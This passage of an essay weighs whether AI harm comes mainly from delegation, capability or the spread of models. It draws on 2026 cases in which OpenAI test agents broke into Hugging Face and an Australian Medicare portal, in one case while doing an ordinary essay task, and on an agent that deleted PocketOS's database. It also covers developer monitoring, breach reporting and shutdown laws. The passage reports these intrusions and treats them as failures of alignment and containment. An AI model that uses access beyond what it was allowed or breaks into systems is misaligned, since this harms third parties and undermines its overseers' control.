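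In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski also argue that a substantial share of the near-term cyber risk from AI comes from how people deploy and contain models, more than from what the models can do. They object to headlines about models that "went rogue" because such language draws attention away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models that attacked Hugging Face were following OpenAI's instructions to find complicated routes through computer systems, and OpenAI hadn't enforced any reliable boundary.

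OpenAI partly disagrees. It concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The Medicare case makes this easier to believe, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. A student might do its task with a search engine, and internet access is one of the most ordinary tools for an agent. Better containment would still have prevented the break-in. But if a model will break into a government website to finish an essay on health spending, far more everyday uses need strict containment than most companies would expect.

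The reply also limits the usefulness of the delegation argument, which was attractive because an organisation controls the authority it grants. OpenAI controlled the authority of its agents, but Hugging Face and Services Australia didn't, and neither could have asked OpenAI to stop a test they had never heard of. Even if the harm came entirely from delegation, the two organisations would have been no safer without agents of their own.

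Woodward and Rogoyski add that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a leading model. This is good advice for a company that runs agents. For a potential victim, containment instead means limiting what an intruder can reach, which reduces the damage from someone else's mistake but doesn't make the mistake less likely.

The existence argument has a weakness of its own. A model that nobody uses harms nobody, so "existence in other hands" has to mean that somebody will eventually use it carelessly or maliciously. How likely that is depends on how many hands there are. Say that each organisation with a dangerous model has a 1% chance a year of letting it do serious harm. With five such organisations, the chance of at least one incident a year is

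1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%,

and with 200 it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The 1% figure is invented, and the organisations' chances wouldn't really be independent. Still, the two arguments become hard to tell apart as capable models spread, because once enough people have such a model, someone will almost certainly delegate to it badly. Competition makes this more likely, since whoever removes checks first gains an advantage.

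### Removing one factor at a time

One way to compare the arguments is to take real cases and ask what would have happened if the harmed organisation had delegated nothing to software, if nobody else had given a model tools, or if the software had been much less capable.

| Case | Harmed organisation delegates nothing | Nobody else gives a model tools | Much less capable software |
|---|---|---|---|
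| Knight Capital's trading losses, 2012 | Harm avoided | No difference | No difference |
| Air Canada's wrong advice, 2022 | Harm avoided | No difference | No difference |
| PocketOS's deleted database, 2026 | Harm avoided | No difference | Uncertain |
| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | No difference | No difference | Harm avoided |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No difference | Smaller or avoided | Smaller |
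| Hugging Face, 2026 | No difference | Harm avoided | Probably avoided |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | No difference | Harm avoided | Probably avoided |

The entries are judgements about what might have happened otherwise, and some are open to argument. The spies could have hired more people or used another company's model. A less capable agent might never have found the token used to delete PocketOS's database, or might have caused a clumsier accident. The table leaves out the strike on the school in Minab because nobody has established whether AI contributed to it.

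Knight Capital, Air Canada and PocketOS were all harmed by software they had deployed themselves, and could have prevented the harm by giving it less authority. Making the software less capable wouldn't have helped Knight or Air Canada, and a better chatbot might have given Air Canada's passenger the right answer. Claims that greater capability means greater danger don't fit these cases.

The victims' own restraint made no difference in the three intrusions. If the models had been much weaker, OpenAI's agents would probably have stayed inside the test, or accepted the refusal from the Australian website. Capability and tools both mattered in these cases, and removing either would probably have protected Hugging Face.

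The suspension of Fable 5 fits neither argument well. Companies that used the model only for advice lost it just as suddenly as those that let it act, so limiting the model's authority didn't help. Nobody attacked these customers either. The government acted because the model was capable enough to worry it, and the less capable Opus 4.8 stayed available. A tested alternative would have protected customers.

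### Which hazard is largest, and who can reduce it

People who argue about the "main" hazard often confuse the question of how much harm something could do with the question of who could do anything about it. The answers differ, and an organisation needs to know both.

#### The largest hazard

The recorded losses make delegation look worse. Knight Capital lost over $460 million through software far simpler than any language model. The intrusions at Hugging Face and Services Australia exposed some internal data. Nobody has published an estimate of what the espionage campaign cost its victims, and the value of stolen secrets is hard to measure.

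But organisations usually notice when their own software goes wrong, whereas an intrusion may go unnoticed for months. Services Australia learned about its intruder only because OpenAI went looking. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told a parliamentary hearing in October that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That is reassuring, but each company is checking its own records, and other developers may not have looked.

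Expert forecasts support this argument. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks as more severe than loss of human agency. They expect more harm than has occurred so far. This could mean that they are too pessimistic or that the worst uses of capable models haven't happened yet, and three intrusions with limited damage aren't enough to tell which.

#### What an organisation can reduce

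An organisation can limit the harm from delegating decisions to a model, as the hypothetical bank did by letting its model decide only small payments. But no change the bank makes to its own model would similarly limit what an intruder could take.

An organisation can still make an intrusion less likely and less damaging. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, while Services Australia didn't notice at all. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents at Hugging Face moved through several systems over a weekend and produced much more activity to detect. But Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)), and a minister asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better protected site.

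Handling warnings faster would also help. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia at 2:42am on a Thursday, but nobody opened it until the daily check of that inbox on Friday afternoon, about 35 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday, which would have given an intruder still inside five more days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

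Some of an organisation's exposure comes through its suppliers. It can choose them more carefully, but it can't manage their security. In 2025, problems at third parties accounted for 27% of the incidents that British financial firms reported to the Financial Conduct Authority. Of those third-party incidents, 37% were cyber-related, so about one in ten of all reported incidents was a cyber problem at a third party.

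#### What only developers and governments can reduce

Developers can stop their tests from reaching other people's systems, and can tell victims promptly when a test does. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. The Medicare warning had taken 83 days, but he credited the monitoring with allowing OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

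A developer can also cut off customers who misuse a hosted model, as Anthropic did once it discovered the spies. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer would have had no account to ban. Governments can influence which models developers publish, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

In Australia, the company responsible for such a break-in has so far decided whether to report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. Albanese has promised one, along with a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. His government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The published recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting.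 The government hasn't yet explained what would count as a model out of control or how quickly a company would have to report it.

Laws can easily miss incidents that begin in developers' own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators focus on the terms of public release, whereas the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would make large developers report certain serious events, such as a loss of control, but only when they happen outside structured testing. Both of OpenAI's intrusions began in tests, so the bill might not have required the company to report either.

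The bill would also require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. A shutdown could protect a company like Hugging Face from an attack in progress, but a bank abroad that used the same model to screen payments would lose access to the model at the same time.
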